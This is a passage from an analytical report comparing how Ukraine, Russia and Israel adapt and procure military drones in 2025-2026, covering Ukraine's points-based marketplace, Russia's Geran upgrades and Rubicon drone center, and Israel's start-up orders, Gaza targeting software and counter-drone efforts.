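Forecasts for 2026 vary for much the same reason. The Council on Foreign Relations expects five to six million systems. Molloy writes that the industry could double its output with continued foreign funding, which would mean about nine million FPVs. In June, Deputy Defense Minister Mstyslav Banik said the industry could make up to 20 million drones a year if allies paid for them.

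Money is the main limit on Ukraine's defense production. Between $25 billion and $40 billion of production capacity is underused for lack of capital. The agency's drone contracts for the first half of 2026 were worth roughly $7.5 billion. The European Union planned to set aside €6 billion for drones in a two-year loan, which would help but is far less than Ukraine needs to use its full capacity.

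OSW reports that Ukrainian drone companies earned up to UAH 100 billion in 2024, with net profits of more than UAH 13.8 billion, a margin of about 14 percent. But even a profitable company may not have the cash to buy parts for 10,000 drones before it is paid. In 2026 the procurement agency introduced advance payments for manufacturers whose drones perform well. Lack of money also slows adaptation, because a unit that has spent its budget can't order an improved drone.

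### The costs of choice

Ukraine has a very large number of different weapons because hundreds of units choose their own. DOT-Chain offered more than 180 FPV models within four months of opening. Its whole catalogue, which also includes ground robots, jammers and munitions, grew from nearly 800 items in the spring of 2026 to 1,181 in August, according to InternetUA's *Через DOT-Chain Defence військові за рік отримали понад мільйон дронів* (2026), and more than 1,800 in November. Different models may need different batteries, controllers, spare parts and training, and a mechanic who can fix one may not be able to fix another. Molloy writes that the industry has begun to standardize to avoid what Ukrainians call a "zoo of drones".

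Quality also varies, and ranking drones by their combat record should help units avoid the worst models. But a drone can also rank high because good crews fly it. Suppose that expert crews hit their targets 60 percent of the time and ordinary crews 30 percent, with either of two identical drones. If experts fly 80 percent of the missions with one drone and 20 percent with the other, the two will score 54 and 36 percent. The General Staff would then buy more of a drone that is no better. Comparing drones within the same unit would remove much of this error, but only works for units that fly both. A new drone has no combat record, so it still needs grants, donors or a brigade willing to try it.

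Points also tend to go to units that are already strong. In the May ranking that Janes reported, a special operations center of Ukraine's security service earned 101,074 points, worth nearly $12 million, and a drone brigade called Madyar's Birds earned 66,718. Together, these two of the program's more than 400 units took 18 percent of the total. The program is partly meant to work this way, since good crews can make better use of more drones. Brave1 also studies the best units to learn what they do differently. But a unit that earns more points can buy more drones and use them to earn still more points, even if a weaker brigade is holding a more dangerous part of the front.

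The state has also favored some units directly. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says it gave the units in Drone Line, a presidential project to expand drone forces, their own budget for the marketplace. *Defence Ministry launches "Basic Level" project* quotes Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov acknowledging that supply among brigades "remains uneven". Dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reported that the unevenness makes it hard for brigades to plan operations.

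Points may also affect which targets crews attack. If hitting a vehicle earns more points than hitting a supply path that matters to the neighboring battalion, a crew short of drones has a reason to choose the vehicle. Awarding points for reconnaissance and resupply reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because headquarters can't set point values for every local situation. It's also hard to know how often crews choose badly, because the system records only the targets they hit.

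### Moving purchases back to the center

The government is now trying to fix some of these problems with central purchasing. On January 1, 2026, it merged its agency for non-lethal supplies into the Defence Procurement Agency (Janes). In June the agency announced its first large competitive tender for drones, covering heavy bombers and medium-range strike drones (*Launching the first competitive tender to procure bombers and middle-strike UAVs*). In August it opened a tender for fiber-optic FPV drones with the ministry's technical specifications (LB.ua, *Military to receive first FPV drones with fibre-optic control*, 2026).

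The fiber-optic tender quickly led to a public dispute. The manufacturer General Cherry said the specifications might have been written to fit one product and called the procedure illegal. Serhiy Sternenko, a volunteer who runs a foundation for military aid, accused the company of trying to wreck the tender and of paying for hostile posts on Telegram. According to dev.ua, he also said its lawsuits and gossip were endangering the purchase of "hundreds of thousands" of drones. LB.ua's *Скандал навколо тендера на оптоволоконні дрони* (2026) reported that the purchase would go ahead. Both sides had a stake in the outcome, and neither accusation proves corruption. But a biased specification in an order this large can do far more damage than one brigade's bad choice.

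The government's main argument for tenders is price. In July, Fedorov said that tenders had saved about $100 million on artillery shells and billions of dollars on drones, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Федоров розповів, як Міноборони зекономило мільярди доларів на відкритих тендерах*. The drone figure is hard to reconcile with the published results. Even $2 billion would be more than a quarter of the value of the agency's drone contracts for the first half of the year. *Defense Procurement Agency orders drones worth 2.5 billion* reports that in one week of tenders in April, the agency bought 14,125 drones for UAH 2.46 billion and saved UAH 103.84 million, or about 4 percent. Fedorov may have included bigger tenders or compared prices with much older ones.

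The ministry also points to a tender for long-range 155 mm shells that saved more than 16 percent. But a shell that works today will probably still work next year, and that is much less certain for a drone. In the earlier model, freezing a drone's design for six months instead of updating it monthly roughly halves its average effect, so the price would have to fall by about half for the same budget to achieve the same total effect. A contract could let the manufacturer change the radio or camera partway through, but that would make it harder for the agency to compare bids, especially if it chooses mainly by lowest price.

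A project called Basic Level has a similar tradeoff. It guarantees frontline units a minimum number of the most widely used drones each month. Brigades can then plan operations months ahead, and manufacturers get guaranteed orders for 6 to 12 months, which should make it easier to expand their factories. But in the same model, a design frozen for 12 months would average only 25 percent of its original effect. It would probably make sense to buy frames, motors and batteries centrally in bulk, and to let units and engineers keep changing the radios, cameras and software. That would require common connections between parts, which Ukraine has only begun to standardize.

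### What a peacetime force could copy

Ruzic argues that Ukraine's system as a whole depends on a threat to the country's existence, which leads the public to donate, regulators to tolerate shortcuts, and engineers to risk their lives near the front. A peacetime government can't order people to feel that urgency, and it would have trouble justifying a weapon that injured its own soldiers because someone had skipped a test. Ruzic thinks other forces could still place engineers with units, set up organized ways to adopt commercial technology, and tie contracts to combat performance.

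The marketplace is the easiest part to copy, because it mostly needs a catalogue, a budget for each unit and an agency that pays promptly. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in August that NATO, France and the United States had announced similar platforms, according to InternetUA. A peacetime version could keep full safety testing for explosives and let units choose freely among approved drones.

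A peacetime army would find the points system harder to copy because it has no confirmed hits to reward. It could award points in exercises against a skilled opposing team with its own jammers, but crews might then learn to beat that team instead of a real enemy. Until the fighting ends, allied companies can get some real combat data through "Test in Ukraine", a program that began in July 2025 and lets foreign manufacturers try their products in the war.

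Low peacetime demand is another obstacle. Militarnyi estimates that one Ukrainian brigade needs 1,000 Mavic-type drones a month. A brigade that loses only a few dozen a year in training would give manufacturers little reason to keep improving them. To keep several companies in business, a peacetime army would have to buy and deliberately use up far more drones than it needs.

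## Russia: copying and mass production

Ukraine's forces use more than 550 types of unmanned system, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid*. Russia has concentrated on mass-producing a much smaller range, Kirichenko writes, and it has left much of the early experimenting to Ukraine. FPRI's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes the usual pattern: Ukraine introduces a new kind of drone or ground robot, and Russia copies it and often scales it up more effectively. (FPRI is the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank.)

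### The advantage of going second

The side that tries new ideas first also spends resources on the ones that fail. A copier can pick one or two designs that already work, and its factories can then order the same parts in bulk. It also avoids fielding many different models, the "zoo of drones" that Ukraine has.

Copying takes time, though. Suppose one army starts making 1,000 of a new drone each month, and its enemy needs three months to copy the design but then makes 3,000 a month. The copier catches up in total output four and a half months after the first army started production. If the design stays useful for six months, the copier will have made 9,000 drones to the inventor's 6,000, but if it becomes useless after four, the copier will have made only 3,000 to the inventor's 4,000. Copying should therefore work better for lasting changes, such as a new way of controlling drones, than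 for a new radio frequency that the enemy can jam within weeks.

Russia also innovates. Black (2025), in *Russian Drone Warfare*, credits it with the first FPV drones guided by fiber-optic cable, a technology on which Ukraine had to catch up.

### The Geran

Russia received its first Shahed drones from Iran in August 2022, and Ukrainian forces found the wreckage of one near Kupiansk on September 13. About two months later, Russian officials agreed to pay $1.75 billion for the right to build the drone at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. Russia calls its version the Geran. Black reports that the cost per drone fell from $200,000 for imports to $35,000 for those made in Russia. That probably overstates the gain in efficiency, since the first figure is the price Iran charged and the second is a production cost.

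CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces how the drone then changed.

| First reported | Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Russian satellite receiver and Chinese engine | Reliance on Iranian parts |
| November 2023 | Black paint | Visibility at night |
| November 2023 | Phone modem taped to the tail fin | Unknown positions of air defenses |
| January 2025 | Antenna with 8 elements in a circle | Jamming |
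| March 2025 | Antenna with 16 elements | Better jamming |
| Summer 2025 | Radios that relay signals from drone to drone | No way to redirect a drone in flight |
| 2025 | Air-to-air missile | Helicopters and interceptor drones |
| 2026 | Geran-4 and Geran-5, jets with new airframes | Faster interception |

The Geran's antennas show the contest with Ukrainian jammers most clearly. An antenna with several elements can cancel interference from particular directions, and each added element lets it resist one more jammer, so four elements can resist three jammers and 16 can resist 15. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May, and what appears to be a Russian technical report blamed a badly designed eight-element antenna that was just two four-element units side by side. The report recommended arranging the elements in a circle, and by January 2025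 the Geran had a circular antenna made in China.

CSIS says the Geran changes at a pace of weeks rather than years, but many of its own dates suggest a pace of months. The Geran got a new four-element antenna in mid-2023, and the next confirmed increase in elements came about 18 months later. After that, new antennas appeared every two or three months. The modem took about 19 months to go from one taped-on experiment to almost every Geran. An experiment with a Starlink satellite terminal in September 2024 did not lead to wider use.

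Ukraine shot down a Geran on October 15, 2025, seven days after workers had installed its satellite receiver. This is the best evidence for a cycle of weeks, but it only shows how quickly Russia launches a finished drone, not how long engineers take to design an improvement. Launching drones that quickly does get improvements into use sooner, because the army doesn't have to use up a stockpile of old drones first.

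Russia builds Geran drones at two sites, which often solve the same problem differently. Alabuga tends to improvise, and students at its technical college may have built the first modem. The other factory, in Izhevsk, generally makes better-finished drones. Izhevsk relied mostly on Russian antennas while Alabuga bought Chinese ones, so a shortage of either would not have stopped all production. When both wanted a bigger warhead, Izhevsk was the one that improvised, putting two smaller charges back to back, while Alabuga fitted a single larger one. CSIS can't tell whether the factories compete or cooperate, though they sometimes arrive at the same solution. Running two designs gives Russia some of the variety that Ukraine gets from hundreds of companies, while requiring far fewer sets of spare parts.

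Swapping parts was no longer enough for the jet-powered Geran-3. It could fly at 300 miles per hour, twice as fast as the propeller version, but the old airframe was too weak for that speed, so Russia had to design new airframes and rebuild its production lines. Ukrainian intelligence reported in August 2026 that Russia had stopped making the Geran-3, after earlier cutting drone output to prepare for its successors. Iran's jet version first appeared over Ukraine in January 2024, so Russia took at least two years to develop an airframe that suited the engine. That is still quick, and CSIS doubts that American rules would let a manufacturer keep changing LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, as fast as Russia changes the Geran.

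### Rubicon

Units need to know how to use a design to benefit from it. Early in the war, volunteer groups such as "Judgment Day" developed much of Russia's expertise with small drones, but their lessons spread unevenly and their money came partly from donations. Defense Minister Andrei Belousov created the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies on August 2, 2024, to combine research, buying, training and combat in one organization. FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) describes Rubicon as partly a response to Ukraine's own elite drone units.

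Rubicon, a well-funded Russian drone center, has combat detachments that mainly hunt Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles well behind the front. If the detachments succeed, Ukrainian infantry run short of food and ammunition and have fewer drones protecting them. Rubicon gets equipment directly from manufacturers and tells them what to fix, which shortens the time between versions. It also tries out new tactics and teaches them to crews from ordinary units. Its training department has six platoons of 18 people, and its analysts study how drones perform. Russia has tried to get from this one center the kind of feedback that Ukraine gets from hundreds of units and a marketplace.

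The center proved itself in Russia's Kursk region, where its fiber-optic drones helped cut the Ukrainian forces' main supply route. It then grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, and its standard detachment expanded from 149 positions to 474. Each of the larger detachments has 54 strike teams. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia's Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects* reports that teams like these often use 10 to 15 munitions a day. At that rate, a full detachment would use up the Pentagon's first Gauntlet order in four to six weeks.

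Other Russian units now follow the same model. In October 2024 Belousov ordered five drone battalions for the forces fighting in Ukraine. Sokolov (2026) reports in *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* that by April 2026 Russian military media had counted more than 30 units of the new Unmanned Systems Forces at the front. One of the new units, Strizhi ("Swifts"), said it carried out strikes in close coordination with Rubicon. The branch had about 87,000 people at the end of 2025 and planned to reach 165,000 by the end of 2026, although Russia was missing its monthly recruitment quotas.

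The Institute for the Study of War, another American think tank, had warned about this approach in *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations*. Rubicon's first year contradicted that forecast, but some of the drawbacks have since appeared. Rubicon can take drone crews from regular brigades, which weakens those brigades. Ukraine had the same problem when it expanded its elite drone units. Rubicon has also lowered its standards to grow. Its former commander now runs a rival, the 50th "Varyag" Brigade, and about 600 people went with him. FPRI thinks the brigade may take over Rubicon's central role. Officials have also tried more than once to shrink or remove Rubicon's research arm. If they succeed, Russia would keep a large strike force but lose much of what made Rubicon good at learning.

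### The drone line experiments

Russia also experimented with dividing targets among its drone units. In the summer of 2025 its 2nd Combined Arms Army, which held 32 kilometers of front, stopped letting each regiment use its strike drones as it liked and divided the area into 18 sectors in two bands. Crews in the first band attacked anything within 5 kilometers of the Ukrainian front line. Special forces, reconnaissance and artillery crews attacked supply routes between 5 and 10 kilometers, with an allowance of 560 drones a day. Rubicon was responsible for all deeper targets. The Russians called this arrangement a "drone line", after Ukraine's Drone Line project, which had instead created five elite drone regiments and brigades.

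By the end of the summer, the Center Group of Forces, this army's parent command, had extended the system to 60 sectors in the first two bands and 22 deeper ones. In the fall, it cut these to 54 and 12. The 6th Combined Arms Army tried a different version near Kupyansk, with about 170 crews and bands reaching as far as 35 kilometers. Ukrainian units facing it told FPRI that this version worked. Trying different layouts in several commands is a sensible way to learn, and it doesn't fit the image of a Russian army that waits for orders from Moscow.

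Even with this system and about 1,700 drone crews by the fall, the densest concentration on the front, the Center Group's offensive stalled. FPRI's account suggests some reasons. The command left the naval infantry and the 68th Army Corps out of the system when they arrived as reinforcements, and it had limited FPV use to 4,000 a day. Even if only half the crews flew FPVs, each would have had fewer than five a day, well below the 10 to 15 that strike teams often use, so drones may have been scarcer than crews. The drone line may still have helped, but its effect is hard to judge because Ukraine had sent many of its own best drone units to the same area.

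### Ruzic's case for constraint

Ruzic argues that sanctions and wartime pressure pushed Russia toward better choices. It couldn't wait for perfect weapons, so it accepted technical risk, tested in combat and built what it could make cheaply. Western forces could afford long programs and expensive aircraft, and they bought weapons that are hard to replace or change. Ruzic limits the argument to constraints that force an army to care about speed and cost, and excludes shortages that simply cut off parts or talent.

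His main example is the Lancet, a one-way attack drone made by the Russian company ZALA. It costs $30,000 to $35,000 and often attacks artillery or air defenses worth millions. Operators report problems directly to ZALA, which has improved the antenna, warhead and video link. An export version shown in 2025 can fly for 50 minutes, twice as long as before.

Ruzic wants the Pentagon to compare weapons by cost per effect, the total cost of a program divided by its confirmed results. A $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target. A $30,000 munition that destroys one target costs a tenth of that, but only if every munition hits. If one in ten hits, both weapons cost $300,000 per target.

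Russia claimed that 77.7 percent of Lancets hit their targets by mid-2024. Ruzic reports this as a claim and concedes that military secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the failure rate. Counting published videos can't settle it, because Russia chooses which ones to publish. If Russia launched 1,000 Lancets, 400 hit, and it published videos of 350 hits and 100 misses, the videos would show a hit rate of 78 percent when the real rate was 40 percent.

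At a 40 percent hit rate, a $30,000 Lancet would still cost only $75,000 per hit, so Ruzic's point about cost doesn't depend on the Russian figure being right. The bigger problem is that the calculation ignores the second drone usually needed to find the target and the chance that a hit only damages it. The Reaper's figure also omits its missiles, fuel and crew. Low cost helps defenders too. Engelsberg Ideas' *The West’s military malaise* reports that Ukrainian interceptors costing $3,000 to $5,000 stop 70 percent of Shaheds, which cost about ten times as much.

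Ruzic's evidence on speed is less precise. He writes that ZALA responds "within weeks", but later gives Russia and China adaptation cycles of 6 to 18 months. Both could be true if the first figure describes a new antenna and the second a new model, but only the first would support the claim that Russia adapts within weeks.

Constraint also doesn't reliably lead to innovation. Russian units relied for years on illicit access to Starlink, a known weakness, and had no good replacement when SpaceX cut them off in February 2026. Scarcity doesn't fully explain the Lancet either, since it used smuggled Nvidia computer modules. CSIS argues that Western parts arriving through China let Russia keep its existing designs and avoid innovating. Ruzic's examples better fit the narrower claim that pressure helps when engineers hear about failures quickly and are allowed to fix them.

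### What Russia's partners pass on

Copying is easier when partners have already done the work. Ryan's *Adaptation War* describes Russia's loose learning bloc with China, Iran and North Korea as a "knowledge market", in which a lesson that one country learns about American weaknesses can benefit all four. The Shahed is the clearest case. Russian officials inspected drones at an Iranian airfield in June 2022, and deliveries began that August. The same month, Russia reportedly flew Iran cash and three captured Western missiles to study. Russia calls its version of the Shahed the Geran, and eventually made nearly 90 percent of it at home with little further help from Iran.

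China sends Russia parts and increasingly shares training with it. Ukrainian intelligence says 180 Russian troops have trained in China and 550 Chinese troops in Russia. The Chinese seem to be getting more out of the exchange, because Russia has the combat experience. Chinese fiber-optic cable has become essential to Russian drones. CSIS says Russia could create Rubicon only because of Chinese cable, after Ukraine had knocked out Russia's only fiber plant. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ukraine struck the plant in April 2025, eight months after Belousov created Rubicon.

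Ryan also stresses that the four countries learn unevenly, because each military has to absorb lessons through its own bureaucracy and culture. The US Army's T2COM (2026) adds that the four distrust one another over intellectual property and plan on different timescales. CSIS finds that Russia easily absorbs shells, components and drone designs but struggles with help that requires it to reorganize, much as Horowitz's theory would predict. North Korean soldiers mostly fight in their own brigades, and in December 2024 some fired on a Russian unit's vehicle and killed eight men.

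Russia buys Chinese satellite images but can't turn them into targets quickly, and its regimental staffs complain that they wait for battalion commanders' permission to strike. In June 2026, by contrast, a Ukrainian drone unit attacked Shahed launch sites at Donetsk airport using coordinates from commercial satellite images about 15 minutes old.

### Who led in the second half of 2026

Around the end of 2025, many observers thought Russia had pulled ahead. The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* reported that Ukraine had effectively lost its drone advantage. By June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations credited Ukrainian innovation, including longer-range drones and greater autonomy, with reversing Russia's recent gains.

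Since then, which side leads has depended on the weapon. Russia's new jet drones gave it an advantage over Ukrainian air defenses at the start of the summer, but Ukraine had removed much of that advantage by December. Muchitsch sees this as the normal pattern, in which Ukraine wears down each Russian advantage within months and Russia then introduces something else. Russia's next advantage may be autonomy. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with drones that use autonomous guidance. Russia has also been sending jet drones in daylight, when they are less effective, and analysts suspect it is using these flights to train and calibrate its autonomous systems.

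Russia also leads for now in short-range drones around Kharkiv, where FPVs have begun reaching the city center. A Ukrainian air-defense officer interviewed in *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit* (Kulish, 2026) said that the surge in FPVs followed Rubicon's arrival nearby and that Ukrainian jammers couldn't yet reliably block the drones' new frequencies.

Ukraine seems to be ahead in medium-range strikes, which hit targets behind the front but short of Russia's deep interior. These strikes have done enough damage that Russia assigned Rubicon to defend occupied territory against them. Rubicon was having trouble protecting even itself. In November, Ukrainian forces hit a Rubicon base in Berdyansk, 107 kilometers behind the front (Hyatt, 2026, *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory*).

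## Israel: reservists, a small defense establishment and emergency buying

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) is small enough that a soldier with a faulty drone may have designed it or know the engineer who did. Israel drafts most of its Jewish citizens at 18, and many stay in the reserves for years afterward. A reserve unit may therefore include a programmer from a drone company, who sees the product fail in the field and returns to work knowing what to change. Ukraine gets a similar result by sending developers to the front. It's hard to measure how much this shortens Israel's iteration cycle, because a fix that starts with a conversation between reservists doesn't produce a contract.

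The links between senior officers and industry are easier to see. Reserve generals run both the Ministry of Defense and its research directorate. Another, Oshri Lugassy, was the IDF's chief engineering officer and now heads the Israeli branch of Ondas, an American company. The Jerusalem Post's *Ondas selected to develop low cost attack drones for IDF* reports that Ondas beat Israel's Elbit and Rafael to a contract for attack drones in August 2026, a week after announcing that David Barnea, a former head of the Mossad intelligence agency, would chair its defense division. The timing doesn't show that the hire won the contract, and the ministry has also blocked Ondas from taking over the company that makes Iron Dome's command software. But such close ties between buyers and sellers make it hard for outsiders to tell why a company won.

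### Emergency orders for start-ups

The Directorate of Defense Research and Development, known by its Hebrew acronym MAFAT, works for both the ministry and the army. It looks for useful technology and pays to develop it, while a separate procurement directorate signs the large production contracts. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, the ministry began working with companies that sometimes had only a handful of employees, according to the business newspaper Calcalist. A start-up can now start working with the ministry through a direct research agreement, a grant, an accelerator or a competition. The ministry's *MAFAT For Startups* counts 300 active start-ups, 137 of which have contributed to the war effort.

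| Period | Orders to start-ups |
|---|---|
| October 2023–September 2024 | NIS 601 million |
| 2025 | NIS 1.08 billion, about a quarter of it from foreign customers |
| January–June 2026 | About NIS 1 billion |

One shekel (NIS) is worth roughly a third of a US dollar. The first figure, from Globes' *Jump in Defense Ministry orders from Israeli startups*, covers 86 start-ups and small companies and is five times the previous year's total. The second is from Globes' *Defense Ministry orders boost Israeli startups*, and the third is from the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Director General Meets Leading Defense-Tech and Startup CEOs on Strategy* (2026). The counts aren't perfectly consistent. Globes' *Israeli startups provide IDF with tech advantage* had already put wartime deals at about NIS 1 billion after ten months, perhaps because it counted contracts differently.

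Start-ups still get a small part of the money. The Ministry of Defense announced on March 25, 2026, that it had bought more than NIS 10 billion of Israeli-made equipment since the start of the year. Start-up orders for the whole first half of the year were therefore less than a tenth of that. Three companies, two of them state-owned, make 95 percent of the Israeli defense industry's sales, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How Ukraine exposed Israel's drone production problem*. They mostly work under cost-plus contracts, which cover their costs and add a profit, so they have little reason to design cheap products.

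Emergency buying lets Israel acquire equipment faster than this older system does. For example, the army used eight radars from the Israeli company Magos in operations and then ordered hundreds for NIS 21 million, according to The Yeshiva World's *DRONE DEFENSE*. Using the radars in operations before ordering hundreds was sensible, and it resembles Ukraine's practice of using combat results to guide purchases.

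### Targeting software in Gaza

Israel moved fastest where its military could write its own software. Its military intelligence branch has technical units with their own programmers, the best known being Unit 8200. These units don't need a tender for software they write themselves, and an analyst who wants a change can ask a colleague to make it.

Two of the resulting programs, the Gospel and Lavender, became controversial during the war in Gaza. According to an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, archived by the AI Incident Database, the Gospel marks buildings that the army says militants use, and Lavender marks people. John reports in *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza* that the investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officials. Elliott (2024) explains in *Expedient or Reckless?* that most of the allegations concern the first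 weeks of the war.

Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant the person matched. Its list of potential targets reportedly reached 37,000 people at one point (Fortune, 2024). Anonymous officials said that the system was accurate about 90 percent of the time and that reviewers spent only seconds on each name. One said the review took 20 seconds, mostly to check that the target was male. Fortune could not verify these accounts.

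If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Ten analysts spending 20 seconds on each name could get through all 37,000 in about 21 hours. At 20 minutes per name, they would need more than five months of eight-hour days. The 20-second check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian, so it would lower the error rate only slightly.

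The army disputes much of this. It did not deny that Lavender exists, but it denied using AI to identify suspected militants and describes such programs as tools for managing intelligence. Under its rules, analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify each target, according to The Conversation. Both accounts could be partly true, because the army is describing its rules and the officials are describing what people did under pressure. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, suggests that reviewers probably hurried because they trusted the machine too much, felt pressure to approve large numbers of targets and were tired.

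The officials also said that the army loosened its criteria to include low-ranking militants and preferred to use unguided bombs against them. Changing a threshold in software can take minutes, which is faster than any drone update in Ukraine. But if the officials are right, this change let the army bomb more people without making Lavender better at distinguishing fighters from civilians. It would look like progress if measured by the number of targets, as American software's target processing did in the war with Iran.

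### Attack drones

Small attack drones are much simpler than Lavender, but Israel was slow to buy them in quantity. Globes reported in 2024 that the ministry would open a tender that August. The tender, for 5,000 FPV drones, came out in March 2025, according to Globes' *IDF issues tender for 5,000 Israeli-made attack drones*. About 25 companies registered.

The drone specification called for an analogue video transmitter from a Hong Kong company. Some bidders had already developed secure digital links and would have had to take them out. Ukrainian manufacturers, meanwhile, were moving from analogue to digital. The Israeli requirement saved tens of dollars per drone. Its supporters said the transmitter only sends pictures to the pilot's goggles and that the army would remove any means of spying.

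XTEND won the tender in August 2025 at about NIS 3,500 a drone, or about NIS 20 million for the whole order, as Globes' *Xtend to supply Israeli army with 5,000 assault drones* reported. One industry verdict was "too little, too late". Deliveries were due to start within two and a half months, according to The Defense Post's *Israeli Ground Forces to Receive 5,000 Kamikaze Drones From Xtend*. The first drone was therefore expected about 15 months after the tender's planned start. The tender took at least five months, slightly longer than the Pentagon's first Gauntlet. At its 2025 rate, Ukraine would produce 5,000 drones in about half a day.

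The ministry changed course in April 2026 with a tender for 12,000 drones that had features such as night vision and did not require Chinese parts. Globes' *IDF to issue tender for 12,000 Israeli-made assault drones* put the price at NIS 20,000 to 25,000 each, roughly six or seven times the earlier price. It also gave a total of NIS 30 million, but 12,000 drones at that unit price would cost NIS 240 million to 300 million. Ondas was one of the bidders. The contract it won in August is for a low-cost drone that it still has to develop for infantry battalions.

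### Defense against drones

Israel was even slower to prepare for Hezbollah's drones. Fiber-optic FPVs appeared in Ukraine in the spring of 2024, and Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed group in Lebanon, was already using a few radio-controlled FPVs against Israel that year. Officers warned at the time that the group would probably adopt fiber-optic ones to avoid jamming, three Israeli officials told The New York Times. Their superiors largely ignored the warning, according to DroneXL (2026). In May 2025 the head of the IDF's Operations Directorate signed a document that described everything within 15 to 20 kilometers of the front as exposed and urged the army to find defenses, Army Radio reported (cited in The Yeshiva World's *IDF Failure Exposed*).

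War with Hezbollah resumed on March 2, 2026, and later that month the group published its first video of a fiber-optic drone hitting an Israeli tank. The drones cost an estimated $300 to $400 each (Stracquadanio 2026, *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon*). On April 26 a first-person-view (FPV) drone killed an Israeli soldier for the first time. One week later, according to Isaac of the news service JNS, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered a NIS 2 billion counter-drone project. The project is worth 100 times as much as the 2025 order for attack drones.

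Israel then moved quickly. *Israel's military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah's latest threat* (Diamond, 2026) reports that the army put up hundreds of thousands of square meters of netting and handed out shotguns. New tactical radars entered use in late May, about two months after Hezbollah's first video, within the range Bendett gave for Ukraine and Russia. Companies were demonstrating equipment almost daily. But The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry reports progress against Hezbollah drones* said in early June that no interceptor drone had stopped more than half its targets. By late June, Hezbollah's drones had killed at least 12 soldiers, a third of Israel's military deaths in Lebanon since March.

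Crissy (2026) reports in *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* that Israel had tested more than 100 countermeasures by mid-August. The pace of attacks had fallen, but a drone had just seriously wounded an officer and two soldiers. Nobody has a very good answer to Hezbollah's first-person view (FPV) drones, and an Israeli security source pointed out that Ukraine doesn't have one either, so it would be unfair to blame Israel for not solving the problem in five months. The stronger criticism is that Israel started late. Fabian writes in *Fatal Hezbollah attack exposes gaps in IDF preparedness for first-person view drones* that nets and shotguns were available in 2024, but Israel began looking for solutions only during the current war.

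Israel's earlier success probably contributed to the delay. Its jammers could bring down Hezbollah's radio-controlled drones, so the existing defenses seemed good enough, much as the Royal Navy's skill with battleships made it slow to see the potential of aircraft carriers. Ynet's *IDF failed to act on FPV drone threat for past 18 months* reports that the Border Defense Corps had most of the responsibility but did not push the work forward. Calcalist's *Israel bets on lasers and nets in drone arms race* describes internal debates and shifting responsibilities. Drone defense needed several parts of the army to agree that there was a problem, whereas Lavender had an obvious owner because the people who wanted it could also build it.

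### The failure of October 7

That kind of delay had already done Israel far more harm on October 7, 2023. The border with Gaza had cameras, remotely controlled guns and data links that sent live pictures to commanders. Calcalist describes how Hamas began by destroying or disabling them, and some of its attackers used small drones to drop grenades. The New York Times later reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack and judged it too ambitious for the group. An analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a superior dismissed the warning.

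The Hamas attack is poor evidence for the view that better technology decides outcomes, at least on the first day of a war. Israel had far better sensors and software than Hamas, but no commander was willing to believe what they showed. This was a failure of what Boyd called orienting. A force that misreads the situation can decide and act quickly and still do the wrong thing. The army also had few troops on the border that morning, a holiday, and more of them might have limited the damage even without a warning.

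The attack also exposes a gap in the case for speed, because an acquisition cycle starts only when a force recognizes a need and so leaves out the time spent ignoring it. If an army takes 18 months to accept a warning and three months to buy a countermeasure, halving the buying time saves six weeks, while halving the time taken to accept the warning saves nine months. Israel's purchasing after October 2023 was fast partly because nobody could still deny the need. The same army then received at least two warnings about fiber-optic drones and did not act until the first deaths, so the shock of 2023 did not fix how it handles warnings.

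### Limits of the Israeli model

Much of what Israel fires comes from the United States. American military aid is worth $3.8 billion a year under an agreement that runs through 2028, and Israel has to spend most of it on American products. Buying faster hardly helps Israel get those weapons sooner, because it has to wait for American factories. The war with Iran made this dependence plain. On March 26, 2026, Israel's Ministry of Defense announced that the 200th aircraft of an airlift of equipment and munitions had landed, and Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, expected both Israel and the United States to run short of munitions. In April, Israel ordered more than $200 million of bombs and other aerial munitions from Elbit. Defense Minister Israel Katz said the order would let Israel fight "without relying on external factors" (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Israel MOD Procures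 Over $200M Elbit Systems Aerial Munitions*, 2026). The ministry's director general, Amir Baram, concedes that munitions independence will take time.

Small production runs are a harder problem for a country of about ten million people. JNS reported a plan to buy about 20,000 Israeli-made drones over five years, or about 4,000 a year. No factory could cut its costs very far at that volume. Exports can add volume, and they are often much larger than domestic orders. The Israeli company UVision won a US Army contract worth $982 million in October 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UVision wins US Army follow-on suicide drone order*. That is more than 160 times the value of XTEND's order from the IDF two months earlier, although it covers several years and a more expensive type of drone. Foreign orders keep engineers employed between wars, but they also give companies a reason to design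 for American requirements and budgets.

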